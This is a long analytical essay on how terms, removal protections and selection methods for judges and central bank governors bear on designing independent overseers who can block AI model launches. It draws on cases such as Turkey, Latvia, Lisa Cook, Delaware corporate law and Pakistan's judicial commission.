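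Researchers also disagree about the direction of the change. In *Judicial Decision Making*, Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015) also used Pennsylvania data, and found evidence that judges known for harshness become milder before an election, while those known for leniency become harsher. If overseers behave like this, a director known for blocking launches might approve a doubtful one shortly before her renewal to look reasonable.

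### When a governor or legislature decides

State governments are often parties to the cases that judges hear, while voters seldom are. Shepherd (2009, *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*) examined more than 28,000 state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998 to see whether judges favoured the government when a governor or legislature would decide whether they got another term. Overseers at an AI company are in a similar position if the executives they restrain have a say in renewing their terms.

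The table shows how much more likely other judges were to vote for the government than judges who face only a yes-or-no vote without an opponent. Asterisks mark differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Who decides on another term | All judges | Judges in their last term before mandatory retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 6 points* | 4 points |
| Legislature | 9 points* | 11 points* |
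| Voters, with party labels on the ballot | 3 points | 0 points |
| Voters, without party labels | 1 point | 3 points |
| Nobody, because the judge has permanent tenure | −4 points | Does not apply |

The bias also grew as the decision approached, by about 1.6 points a year for judges whom a governor would reappoint. Gratitude for the original appointment can't easily explain this, since it should be strongest at the start. In California and New Hampshire, where the governor makes the first appointment but does not control the next term, judges were less likely than the comparison group to favour the government. But these are only two states, and Shepherd admits that governors who control reappointment may simply make decisions that hold up better in court.

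Shepherd wrote in her abstract that the effect disappears when judges can no longer seek reappointment, but her figures for the last term are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. Under governors, the effect fell from 6 points to 4, and the last-term sample, about a tenth of the size, is too small to tell the two numbers apart. Under legislatures, it did not fall at all, which Shepherd thinks is because these judges remained loyal to the politicians who had appointed them.

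A second article by Shepherd, *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting* (2009), found that judges' votes leaned Republican when Republicans would decide whether to keep them in office, and Democratic when Democrats would. Judges with permanent tenure or in their last term did not show this pattern.

### The same judges, before and after

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of reappointment is to follow the same people into a term they know is their last. Kang and Shepherd (2026) did this in *Free to Judge Revisited* with 31 elected state supreme court justices who reached the mandatory retirement age between 2000 and 2023. They coded almost 6,900 votes in cases between a business and either an individual or a government body, and compared these votes with the share of each justice's campaign money that came from business.

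While the justices could still run again, each additional percentage point of business money was associated with a 0.53-point higher chance of a vote for the business. In their last term the figure was 0.45, about 15% lower. In an earlier book, Kang and Shepherd compared retiring justices with other justices and found a much larger drop of half to two-thirds. The newer estimate is more convincing because differences between justices cannot explain it, though it covers only 31 justices.

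Even in the last term, most of the link between money and votes remained. Kang and Shepherd attribute this remaining link to donors backing candidates who already agree with them. If so, ending reappointment frees an overseer from some pressure but does not change the views she arrived with, which depend on who chose her.

Studies of death penalty cases also suggest that the rules for keeping office affect how judges decide. *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions* (Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly, 2014) compared over 12,000 decisions by state supreme court judges and found the greatest pressure to uphold death sentences in states with nonpartisan elections. LSE's *State supreme court justices are more likely to reverse death penalty sentences* (2014) reports that justices with shaky electoral support were more willing to cast unpopular votes in these cases once they reached their final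 term.

### What long tenure costs

In *The Performance of Elected Officials*, Ash and MacLeod (2016) found that state supreme court judges did worse work in years when they had to fight a contested election, because campaigning took time away from their cases. They studied nearly 400,000 opinions written between 1947 and 1994, and measured quality largely by how often later judges cited them. People who can't lose their jobs might still stop working hard, however.

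Some states replaced contested elections with unopposed ones, which judges almost never lose. Judges first elected in nonpartisan races then did better work, while the work of those first elected in partisan races stayed the same, so job security didn't make either group lazier. The improvement probably wouldn't carry over to an AI company, because trustees have no campaigns to run.

Tenure with no end date has a clearer drawback. Ash and MacLeod (2020), in *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved Performance on U.S. State Supreme Courts*, studied states that introduced a retirement age between 70 and 75. Opinions those courts wrote after the change received about 25–30% more favourable citations from later judges.

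The judges' average age fell by only two to four years, too little to explain the improvement. Ash and MacLeod found that younger judges wrote more once their oldest colleagues had left, and that the most able retirees often came back part-time. A frequently cited opinion may still be wrong, so these findings are evidence about influence and output rather than sound judgment. Even so, they count against Hamilton's opposition to retirement ages, and a pension would address his worry about how an elderly judge would earn a living.

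Ash and MacLeod chose to study judges partly because a judge's job has hardly changed over the decades. The job of overseeing an AI company is less stable. Someone who began a ten-year term in late 2016 would have taken office before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even if she stayed sharp, she could have had to relearn most of the subject. Unlike a retirement age, a fixed term helps with this problem.

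### Who corrects a protected overseer?

Long terms that free directors from seeking reappointment also protect directors with bad judgment. Suppose the director with the deciding vote has misread the safety tests, or still applies a standard that made sense for much weaker models. If she has nine years left, she could wrongly block every launch in that time. The company would lose sales, and if its customers moved to a less careful competitor, blocking the launches wouldn't make anyone safer.

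A rule that allows dismissal only for cause would not help when an overseer makes honest errors, because these are not misconduct. Declining to renew her term would correct the problem without anyone having to accuse her of anything or prove it. Having to seek renewal might also make her explain her votes and listen to criticism. She would also hold a great deal of power over a technology that affects the public, although the public had not elected her.

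The court studies can't rule out this objection, because they show that decisions change but not which decisions are better. Berdejó and Yuchtman say they do not know whether Washington's judges sentence better early or late in a term. In the surveys they cite, about 83% of Americans thought their local courts were not harsh enough, so a judge who gets tougher before an election may be doing what the public wants.

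But the objection assumes that the right people decide on renewal. Shepherd accepts that elected judges who follow public opinion can at least claim to be accountable. She sees no such defence for appointed judges who favour the government when it is a party to the case. If executives or investors decide whether to renew an overseer, they are in the same position as that government, because the overseer rules on their plans. Renewal then makes the overseer accountable to the people who want the launch, but no more accountable to the people a pathogen might kill.

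A long, nonrenewable term limits both dangers. The overseer has no need to please a reappointing body, and any mistake lasts only until the term ends. Kang and Shepherd recommend such terms for state supreme courts. They also found that money influenced justices less throughout their last term, not only near its end, which suggests that an overseer with a single term would be freer from the first day. The Federal Reserve comes close to this design, because a governor who has served a full 14-year term cannot be reappointed. Its chair, however, holds that position for a four-year term and needs the president's support to keep it.

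A ten-year non-renewable term has drawbacks. An overseer who cannot be reappointed has less reason to impress anyone in her current post and more reason to think about her next one. Ten years is also a long time to keep a bad appointee in a field that changes so quickly. A non-renewable term of five or six years would remove the pressure of reappointment just as completely and end bad appointments sooner, but the company would lose experienced overseers more often, and whoever appoints them would get more chances to reshape the group.

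### How long it takes to replace a majority

Term length matters most when someone wants to change the whole group. If a body has n seats and evenly staggered terms of T years, one term ends every T/n years. The m seats needed for a majority then take between (m − 1) × T/n and m × T/n years to open, depending on how soon the first term ends.

The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, so T/n is two years. A president who relied only on terms running out would need between six and eight years to appoint a majority of four, which is most or all of two presidential terms. The table applies the same formula to a trust with five members, where a majority is three.

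| Terms of the five trustees | How often a term ends | Time until three seats have opened |
|---|---|---|
| One year | All five within a year | Less than a year |
| Five years, staggered | Every year | 2 to 3 years |
| Ten years, staggered | Every 2 years | 4 to 6 years |
| Ten years, all ending together | All at once, every 10 years | Up to 10 years, and then all five open on the same day |

The first row describes Anthropic's trust under the rules it announced in 2023. The last row shows that long terms without staggering only postpone the problem, because every seat could turn over in one bad year. To stagger terms, a company could appoint its first five trustees for two, four, six, eight and ten years, and each successor for ten.

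Staggered terms slow good changes as well as bad ones. If careless trustees gained a majority, replacing them with better ones would take as long as it took them to gain it.

Resignations can open seats quickly even when terms are long. Anthropic's trust lost five trustees in about three years, and at that pace three seats would open in less than two years. If each trustee had a 30% chance of leaving in any year, only about 3% would complete a ten-year term (0.7^10). Some trustees may also time their departures to influence who replaces them. Ash and MacLeod cite evidence that judges time their retirement so that a governor or president from the party they prefer can name the successor.

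A replacement should serve only the rest of the departing trustee's term. If every replacement began a new ten-year term, several resignations in one year would lead to several vacancies at once a decade later. Someone who takes over with only a few months left could reasonably have a full term afterwards, but the company should promise that in advance, because deciding it later would amount to reappointment.

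Whether a company should abolish reappointment depends on who does the reappointing. Anthropic's trustees renew one another, so the pressure on a trustee comes mainly from her colleagues, and long single terms would remove it. The directors whom the trustees elect, however, have a reason to follow the trustees' wishes if they want to stay on the board, and this is how the trust influences a company it does not manage. Giving those directors ten protected years would weaken the trust, because a director who sided with the executives could ignore the trustees until the term ended.

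## Do protections against removal hold when they are tested?

A ten-year term protects an official very little if someone can end it early. Most officials with protected terms never have that protection tested, because nobody tries to remove them. When governments have tried, the results have varied. Courts put a Latvian central bank governor and a group of Polish judges back to work, while Turkish central bank governors with a fixed term lost their jobs overnight.

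### When governments replace central bank governors

In *When Is a Central Bank Governor Replaced?* (2010), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan studied governors in 137 countries from 1970 to the mid-2000s. Governors were more likely to leave before their legal term ended when inflation was high, when the country was politically unstable and around elections. High inflation may be a fair reason to replace a governor, or the government may just want someone to blame. Elections and instability have much less to do with the governor's performance. An AI company's overseers would face similar risks from a new chief executive, a takeover or a shortage of money, so an overseer who has gone five years without any of these can't assume that her protection works.

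*Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* (Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu, 2011) classifies each change of governor by whether the governor left before the term ended and whether the successor was an ally of the government. In 42 countries between 1972 and 2006, inflation tended to rise when a government replaced a governor early with an ally. A government that already planned to spend heavily might make such a change first, so the new governor may not have caused all of the increase. Still, the finding suggests that an executive gains much less from dismissing an overseer if someone else picks the successor.

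Turkey changed its central bank governor three times in 21 months. The central bank law had long given the governor a five-year term and allowed dismissal only in narrow circumstances, such as taking a forbidden outside post. In 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, new decrees shortened the term to four years and let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint the governor alone. Erdoğan dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019, saying the governor had ignored repeated requests to cut interest rates. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut the main rate from 24% to 8.25% in less than a year. Erdoğan replaced him in November 2020, after the lira had fallen sharply.

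Uysal's successor, Naci Ağbal, had been a finance minister in Erdoğan's government, so Vuletin and Zhu would probably have counted him as an ally. But he raised the rate to 19%, and Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase. The lira fell by as much as 15% when markets reopened. The fourth governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, began cutting rates that September, and official inflation rose from about 16% when he took over to more than 85% in October 2022. Energy prices were rising worldwide at the time, but few other countries had inflation nearly as high. No court reversed any of the dismissals.

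### Latvia had to show its evidence

In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe. It released him on bail but barred him from working as governor. Latvia uses the euro, so its governor also sits on the council that sets interest rates for the euro area. EU law limits the grounds for removing him and lets him challenge a removal directly in the EU Court of Justice. Rimšēvičs and the European Central Bank both brought challenges there.

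Latvia argued that it had only suspended its central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, not dismissed him. In *Rimšēvičs and ECB v Latvia* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice replied that a suspension can put a governor under the same pressure as a dismissal, so the same rule had to cover both. The court annulled the suspension because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct. This was unusual because the court normally declares that a country has broken EU law and leaves the country to correct it. Rimšēvičs returned to work and finished his term that December.

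In 2023 a court in Riga convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison. He denied the charges and could still appeal. The EU court had ruled only that Latvia had to produce evidence before removing him, not that he was innocent. A rule like that will sometimes keep a corrupt overseer in office for months, which is a real drawback in a company whose overseers vote on dangerous products.

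The court had already found a way to reduce this problem. In July 2018, before it decided the case, it ordered Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name someone to take his place on the euro area's council. Latvia could then keep its vote without Rimšēvičs having to cast it himself while under investigation.

### Lisa Cook is still in office

President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, on 25 August 2025, the first time a president had tried to fire a governor in the institution's 111 years. Five days earlier, the head of the federal housing finance agency had posted a letter accusing her of naming two homes as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, to get better mortgage terms. Cook denies the accusation and considers it a pretext for removing her over interest rates. A federal judge blocked the dismissal about two weeks later, in time for her to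 vote at the September meeting.

The government defended the dismissal with three arguments:

- Courts may not review the president's judgment of what counts as cause.
- Any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence is enough.
- A court can award lost pay afterwards but can't keep the governor in office while the case continues.

The Supreme Court rejected all three, because accepting any of them would in effect have let the president dismiss governors at will. An AI company's contract with an overseer could fail in the same three ways, so it should specify who reviews a dismissal, what counts as cause, and whether she keeps her vote during the review.

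Although Cook won on other points, the justices refused to limit cause to poor performance in office or ineligibility for it, as she had asked. That limit would have ruled out anything she did in 2021 as cause. They said that whether alleged misconduct counts as cause depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to a governor's work. The main question is whether it truly makes the governor unfit or the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.

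The Court decided the case on procedure. Trump had posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" with a link to a news article, and the government argued that this gave her notice. The justices held that Cook was entitled to at least an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. They said a written exchange could be enough, and confirmed in a footnote that the president could try again to remove her.

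Within weeks, in August 2026, Trump told Cook that he was again considering removing her, and in October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to determine whether there was cause, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). The Court's opinion had used the same phrase for a panel that President Taft convened a century earlier, which it cited as an example of more procedure than the law requires. Trump's committee consists of his chief economic adviser, his nominee for labour secretary and an agency head he appointed, as ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported.

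The committee plans to hold its hearing on 14 December. Cook declined in November to attend, although the White House had warned her that the committee might hold her absence against her. Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision Trump had already made. Both sides have asked the judge to pause the lawsuit until after the hearing and expect to report back in early January. More than fifteen months after Trump first tried to remove her, Cook still has her vote, but no court has finally decided whether he has cause.

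Notice and a hearing therefore offer little protection when the person seeking the dismissal also picks the panel. A chief executive could follow the same steps by asking three vice presidents to investigate an overseer. Their hearing would give an outside judge a record to examine, but it could hardly replace that judge's review.

### Why Rebecca Slaughter lost

Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, also had for-cause protection. The statute listed the permitted grounds for removal: inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Trump dismissed her and another Democratic commissioner in March 2025 without alleging any of these. He told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

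A federal judge ordered the reinstatement of Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member, in July, but the Supreme Court suspended that order on 22 September. Nine days later, the justices let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her case continued. Dwyer (2025), in *SCOTUS allows Lisa Cook to stay on Fed into 2026*, called this a sharp break from how the justices had treated officials at other agencies.

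In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and ended for-cause removal protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that the commission "unquestionably exercises executive power", so the president must be able to control it.

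Roberts treated the Federal Reserve differently mainly because of history. He saw it as a successor to Hamilton's national bank, which was also free of presidential control, and pointed to the Fed's separate budget and privately owned regional banks. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases. Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw a contradiction and asked, as quoted by Talking Points Memo, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?"

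The exception may be narrow. In a footnote, the justices warned that they were not approving any new regulatory powers for the Federal Reserve that have little to do with monetary policy. An AI safety agency created by Congress to enforce rules against companies would resemble the trade commission much more than a central bank, so the president could probably dismiss its head at will. That would make overseers with private contracts more important.

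### Judges who lost their jobs without a dismissal

Argentina's constitution gave Supreme Court justices tenure for life, but for much of the twentieth century new governments replaced them anyway. In *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (2002), Gretchen Helmke examined how this affected rulings, using more than 7,500 individual decisions from 1976 to 1995. She found that the justices began to rule against a weak government as it neared its end, under both dictatorship and democracy. They seem to have been trying to please the people who would soon be able to remove them.

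An overseer without secure tenure could behave the same way. She might approve doubtful launches while the chief executive is strong, then start blocking them once investors look for a new one. Her votes would follow changes in power at the company rather than the results of the safety tests, even though the later votes would look brave.

In 1990 President Carlos Menem gained a friendly majority on Argentina's Supreme Court without dismissing anyone, by enlarging it from five justices to nine. Hungary and Poland later used retirement rules to force judges out.

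Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 at the start of 2012. More than 200 judges, many in senior posts, had to leave within a year, and the government did not have to accuse any of them of wrongdoing. Hungary's constitutional court struck down the change that July, and in November the EU Court of Justice ruled it unlawful age discrimination. By then other people held many of the jobs. A law passed in 2013 let the judges choose between returning and taking compensation, but former court presidents could return to their old posts only if those were still vacant.

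András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, criticised the government's court reforms, including the new retirement age. He then lost his post when the new constitution replaced the Supreme Court with a court called the Kúria, whose president needed at least five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. Baka's 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count, so he had to leave three and a half years early. In *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), that court ruled that Hungary had violated his rights and awarded him €70,000 in damages, but he did not get the post back.

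Poland lowered its Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65 in 2018. According to the European Commission, this affected 27 of the 72 sitting judges. One was the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, even though the constitution gave her a six-year term. Judges over 65 could ask Poland's president to let them stay, and he could refuse without giving a reason. The law therefore removed some judges and put pressure on others who wanted to stay.

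The Commission sued on 2 October 2018. Seventeen days later, the EU court ordered Poland to reinstate the judges while it considered the case. Poland's parliament complied in November, and the court ruled against the lower retirement age the following June.

A company could use similar methods. An age limit of 70 for trustees would sound like good governance, but it would remove Ben Bernanke, who is 72, from Anthropic's trust. The company could also adopt a conflict-of-interest rule that excludes the one member with a background in AI safety research, or merge the safety committee into a larger one. Any change to age limits, qualifications or the number of seats should therefore apply only after the sitting overseers' terms end.

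### What the officials who kept their posts had in common

| Who | Attempted removal | Time until a court first ordered relief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey's central bank governors | Decrees, 2019–2021 | Never | All three left at once |
| Ilmārs Rimšēvičs | Suspension, February 2018 | Five months for a substitute, a year for his return | Finished his term |
| Hungarian judges | Early retirement, January 2012 | Six months | Return or compensation, often without the old senior post |
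| Polish Supreme Court judges | Early retirement, July 2018 | Three and a half months | Returned to work |
| Rebecca Slaughter | Dismissal, March 2025 | Four months, but the Supreme Court suspended the order | Lost her post |
| Lisa Cook | Dismissal, August 2025 | Two weeks | Still in office in early December 2026 |

These six cases are among the best-known disputes, and they are too few to establish how often protection works. But everyone who kept or regained a post could turn to a court not controlled by those who wanted them removed. In Latvia and Poland, that court was outside the country.

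Faster court action probably explains much of the difference between Hungary and Poland. Both governments lowered judges' retirement age and lost in the same EU court, but only Poland's judges got an early order reinstating them before the change became permanent. Politics may have mattered too. Gersdorf kept coming to work, crowds protested, and Poland's government could learn from Hungary's experience.

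Narrow grounds for dismissal were less decisive. The law protecting Slaughter listed specific grounds and she lost, while the law protecting Cook says only "for cause" and she kept her post. Still, the grounds gave the judges a standard to apply. The EU court could ask whether Latvia had evidence of serious misconduct, which is much easier to judge than whether Rimšēvičs was a good governor.

The prospect of a political backlash can deter a government from dismissing an official, but only if its leader expects the backlash and cares about it. The lira fell after Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal, but he did not reverse the decision. At an AI company, the backlash may even be directed at the overseers, as it was at OpenAI's directors in 2023. If executives had to publish their reasons for dismissing an overseer, staff, customers and regulators could at least judge those reasons.

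### Shareholders can remove most company directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, whoever holds a majority of the shares that vote in board elections can remove any or all directors, with or without cause. They can do this without a meeting, by written consent, unless the company's charter forbids it. In the launch example, a founder with 51% of the votes could wait until the morning of the vote and then dismiss the director who wants a three-month delay.

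Her fellow directors generally can't do this. They can decline to nominate her again, and they can usually take her off a committee by majority vote. If her authority to halt a launch comes from a seat on the safety committee, executives with enough allies on the board can end that authority without removing her as a director.

The main exception to the shareholders' power is a staggered board, whose directors they can remove only for cause unless the charter says otherwise. A company that elects all its directors every year can't give them this protection. VAALCO Energy, an oil company, tried to, and in 2015 Delaware's Court of Chancery held the provision invalid.

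The Court of Chancery considered what counts as cause in *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), when the president of the company that owned the film studio MGM was fighting for control and his side wanted shareholders to remove two directors. The court held that trying to take control and failing to cooperate with the president were not cause, although a planned campaign of harassment could be. It also required that the directors receive specific charges and a chance to answer them before shareholders voted, much as the Supreme Court later did for Cook.

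A shareholder majority can still take control of a staggered board if it is willing to wait. If a board of seven has groups of two, two and three directors, shareholders can replace four or five of them at two annual meetings, which may be only a year apart. Unless the charter fixes the board's size, they may also be able to enlarge it and fill the new seats, as Menem did with Argentina's Supreme Court.

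Under Delaware law, when one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's directors through a special class of shares, so the company's public shareholders and co-founders can't dismiss those four just for delaying a launch. The limit doesn't cover dismissal for cause, so shareholders as a whole could probably still remove one of them for serious misconduct, unless the charter prevents it.

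The arrangement protects those directors from investors but not from the trustees, who can replace them at any time. The trustees are not directors, so Delaware's rules on removing directors don't apply to them. Their protection against removal depends on the trust agreement, and a Delaware court can also remove a trustee for reasons such as a serious breach of duty.

A dismissed director can use a fast procedure that Hungary's judges lacked, in which the Court of Chancery decides who is rightfully on the board. The court can order both sides to leave things as they are until it rules. But the procedure still usually takes weeks or months, and a company can release a model in an afternoon.

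An AI company could solve this by delaying the effect of a dismissal. Its charter or trust agreement could keep an overseer in her seat, and block the launch of any model she has objected to, until an outside arbitrator has heard the case. If the accusation is serious, she could hand her vote, as the EU court let Rimšēvičs do, to a substitute she named when she took office. The executives would then gain nothing by dismissing her the day before a launch, and the company would not have to leave a vote on a dangerous model with someone it suspects of taking bribes.

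## Does it matter who chooses the overseers?

Choosing an overseer can be quick and private, even if her contract makes dismissing her slow and public by sending the dispute to an outside arbitrator. A chief executive who can't easily remove the director with the deciding vote on a launch therefore has a strong reason to choose someone who already supports it.

Whoever chooses the overseers can usually find one who already agrees with them. Suppose only three in ten qualified people would approve the launch of a model that sometimes helps users make a pathogen. In a pool of ten candidates, there is a 97% chance that at least one would (1 − 0.7^10), and an informal conversation may be enough to find out who. The new director could then have a guaranteed fee, a single ten-year term and full protection from dismissal, and still vote for the launch without being threatened, because she sincerely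 thinks the risk is small.

Being chosen can also influence someone who had no opinion beforehand. Lin (2019) explains in *Beyond Beholden* that the usual worry about directors in companies with a controlling shareholder is that they will want to repay a past kindness or will fear retaliation. Secure pay and tenure reduce the fear, but they do little about gratitude and don't affect overseers who already agreed with whoever chose them.

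### When governors gained power, governments chose friendlier ones

Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They wanted to know whether governments that passed laws to protect their central banks then chose more independent governors. They judged each appointment on three kinds of evidence.

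| Evidence | What made an appointment political | Appointments that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | The governor came straight from a government job, shared the ruling party's ideology or had a relative in it | 44% |
| Press | English-language newspapers described the choice as a political move against the bank's independence | 62.5% |
| Experts | Academic economists who knew the country did not, on balance, consider the governor independent when appointed | 61.2% |

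Some central bank governors have had political ties. Greece's Yannis Stournaras moved from the finance ministry to the central bank in 2014, and the governor Spain appointed in 2006 was married to a Socialist member of Madrid's regional assembly. To gather expert views, the researchers wrote to 587 economists who did not work for the central banks, and 262 replied.

Only 32% of the appointments passed all three tests. Failing one does not prove disloyalty, since a finance minister may be the best-qualified candidate, and even a former minister can defy the government, as Naci Ağbal did in Turkey. Ioannidou and colleagues therefore averaged the tests into a score from 0 to 1, so that a single failed test would not decide the result.

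The average score for appointments stayed roughly flat after 1997, even though central banks' legal independence increased a great deal. If the new laws had worked as intended, the scores should have risen too. Even rules written specifically to protect the governor's appointment, term and dismissal made no visible difference.

The results were worse once a country had given its central bank the power to set policy. Before then, legal protections for the governor had no clear link with the kind of person the government chose. Afterwards, a 0.1 increase in those protections, also measured from 0 to 1, was associated with a score about 0.14 lower. Gaining power over policy was associated with more political appointments only where the governor's protections were above roughly 0.4. Governments apparently cared most about who got the job when the governor would be both powerful and hard to remove.

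Countries often passed several reforms together, so Ioannidou and colleagues could not attribute the change to any one of them. When they compared appointments before and after other reforms, the pattern was strongest for laws that gave the central bank financial independence. The pattern was weaker in countries that were trying to join the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, where outsiders were watching.

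This resembles the seesaw effect that Acemoglu and his co-authors found in government spending. Executives could respond in the same way to a safety committee that has its own money and can stop a launch. They would have little reason to care who sat on a committee that could only write memos.

### What happened under the friendlier governors

The appointment scores predicted how governors behaved. Governors who scored 0.37 higher, a typical difference between governors, were 32% less likely to leave before their term ended. The economists also judged higher-scoring governors to have acted more independently in office. They assessed the appointments and the governors' behaviour in the same 2020 survey, so their memory of a governor's record could have influenced their view of the appointment. But the link remained when the researchers removed the economists' opinion from the score.

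The same difference in scores was associated with inflation about 24% lower, which Ioannidou and colleagues put at 0.46 percentage points, and with a chance of a government debt crisis 4.1 percentage points lower. That is a large difference, because such crises occurred in only about 5.5% of cases. Currency and banking crises had no clear link with the score. A loyal governor may help a government borrow more than it can repay, but a government already in financial trouble may also be more likely to appoint a loyal governor. The researchers accept that their results fit either explanation.

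Investors' reactions are better evidence, because they come before the governor has done anything. Over eleven days around the announcement of a new governor, two-year government bonds returned 0.12% more when the governor's score was 0.37 higher. The effect is small, but it suggests that investors thought the choice of governor mattered.

The score seemed to matter little for inflation where the central bank already had an explicit inflation target. A binding safety standard for launches might similarly limit the damage an overseer friendly to the company could do, so the standard would be most valuable at companies whose executives pick the overseers.

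### Pakistan let judges choose judges

Pakistan provides a cleaner test, because in 2010 it changed who selected its judges without changing their tenure. Until that April, the president appointed the judges of the high courts, which hear most claims against the government. A constitutional amendment then gave the choice to a commission made up mostly of judges. Six of its nine core members were current or former judges, and the others were the law minister, the attorney general and a representative of the bar. Under both systems, judges served until age 62, and the government could not remove them without involving other judges.

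The state won about 50% of its cases before the reform and about 40% afterwards. But Pakistan had also returned from military to civilian rule in 2008, which could explain the drop. *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges* (Mehmood, 2021) uses judges' birthdays to separate the two explanations. Some groups of judges, called benches, had a member who reached the retirement age of 62 in 2010, so they received one of the commission's choices early. Others had no vacancy and kept the president's appointees for longer. A judge's date of birth should not affect how the bench treats the government, so a gap that opened between these benches in 2010 probably came from the new method of selection.

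Mehmood randomly sampled about 8,500 cases from 1986 to 2019 and hired a law firm to record who had won. If 10% of a bench's judges retired in 2010, the state's success rate afterwards was about 2 percentage points lower. Replacing one judge on a typical bench of seven would therefore lower it by almost 3 points. Retirements in 2007, 2008 and 2009, when the president still chose the replacements, had no such effect, so the commission's judges weren't stricter with the government just because they were new.

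The difference appeared in politically important cases. For the same 10% of judges, the state's win rate fell by 3 percentage points in disputes over land it had taken and by 2.3 points in human rights cases. Its conviction rate in ordinary criminal cases did not fall.

Mehmood also looked at the quality of the decisions, because ruling against the government more often doesn't necessarily make a court better. With 10% of the judges replaced, cases took about a month less, and the share decided on the evidence instead of on a technicality rose by about 2 percentage points. The share that legal experts considered correct rose by 1.9 percentage points. These gains are modest, and the last one depends on the experts' views. But the commission's judges did not favour large companies or convict more people under Islamic law, which they might have done if they had been trying to please someone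 other than the government.

The two groups of judges were similar in age, religion, gender and experience, but those the commission chose were about 35% less likely to have run for political office before becoming judges. When Mehmood accounted for all the recorded differences between individual judges, the effect of the reform fell by almost half, so much of it seems to come from the kind of person each method selects. Favours may explain part of the rest. *Judiciary's Achilles Heel* (Mehmood 2018), an earlier draft, found that the commission's judges were less likely to receive residential land under a scheme named after the prime minister.

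The president's appointees did not noticeably change their rulings when the new colleagues arrived. If overseers behave the same way, adding one independent trustee to a friendly group would change only one vote.

Hashimoto, Park and Wu (2024), in *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"*, reran the analysis and found only minor errors, which did not affect the results. In the version published in 2022, Mehmood concluded that "even one degree of separation" between the judiciary and the president matters. The president's appointees already had secure tenure, and the state still won more often in cases before them, which is important for anyone relying on tenure to make overseers independent.

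### How the government got the choice back

Pakistan's politicians gave up the power to appoint judges partly because they hoped independent courts would make another military coup harder. In October 2024, a later parliament took much of that power back. It removed one judge from the commission that appoints judges and added five members: four legislators and a woman or non-Muslim whom the speaker of the National Assembly nominates. That left judges in a minority on the commission, according to ConstitutionNet's *The Story of the 26th Amendment*.

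A second amendment, in November 2025, created a new constitutional court and let the president appoint its first judges on the prime minister's advice. Some of those judges then join the commission that chooses the country's top judges. The International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan* (2025) points out that only five of the commission's 13 members now have to be judges, and that the government will at first have picked at least two of those five.

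A company could change who gets chosen as an overseer by adding seats to the nominating committee, without doing anything to the sitting overseers. Two new seats for "industry experience" might look harmless but could determine who joins the safety committee for the next decade.

Pakistan's commission is one of many judicial councils, which countries set up to balance judges' independence with their accountability. Garoupa and Ginsburg, in *Guarding the Guardians*, compared different designs and found little relationship between councils and the quality of the courts, perhaps partly because countries wanted different things from them. *Failed Expectations* notes that some European countries hoped mainly to make their courts more efficient. The term "judicial council" also covers very different bodies, and Pakistan's commission kept its name when its majority changed. So an AI company that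 announces an independent nominating committee tells outsiders very little until it publishes who the members are and who appoints them.

### Does everyone in the boardroom already know each other?

Peter Conti-Brown's objection that company directors share social and ideological ties with managers applies to every method of selection. People who sit on boards tend to move in the same circles, so different selectors may still choose the same sort of person. The circle in AI is small, and a trust that excluded everyone with a former job, research grant or close friend at any large AI company might exclude most of the people who can interpret a safety test.

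But such ties do not make independence impossible, because in Pakistan it mattered who chose the judges. Judges chosen by the commission ruled against the government more often than those chosen by the president, even though the legal profession there is also small and close-knit and the two groups had much the same background. The difference was that the commission's judges were less likely to have been politicians. Among central bank governors, 44% had no recorded tie to the government, and the differences between governors predicted how they behaved. Independence appears to come in degrees, and a moderate amount can still change decisions.

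Conti-Brown is right that nobody can measure all the ties. Ioannidou and colleagues could find out about former jobs, party loyalties and marriages, but many friendships leave no public record. Pakistan's commission may also have replaced political connections with professional ones, since a lawyer who had embarrassed senior judges was probably less likely to be appointed.

Whom an overseer has ties to also matters. Governors who had already held a senior post at a central bank got higher independence scores than others, and inflation was lower during their terms. They knew the institution well but had not come straight from the government, which wanted low interest rates. At an AI company, the equivalent would be someone from a university or a government testing institute who understands the models but has no obligations to the executives. The company could publish each candidate's past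 jobs, funding and family links, and ask outside researchers for their opinion before the appointment instead of decades later.

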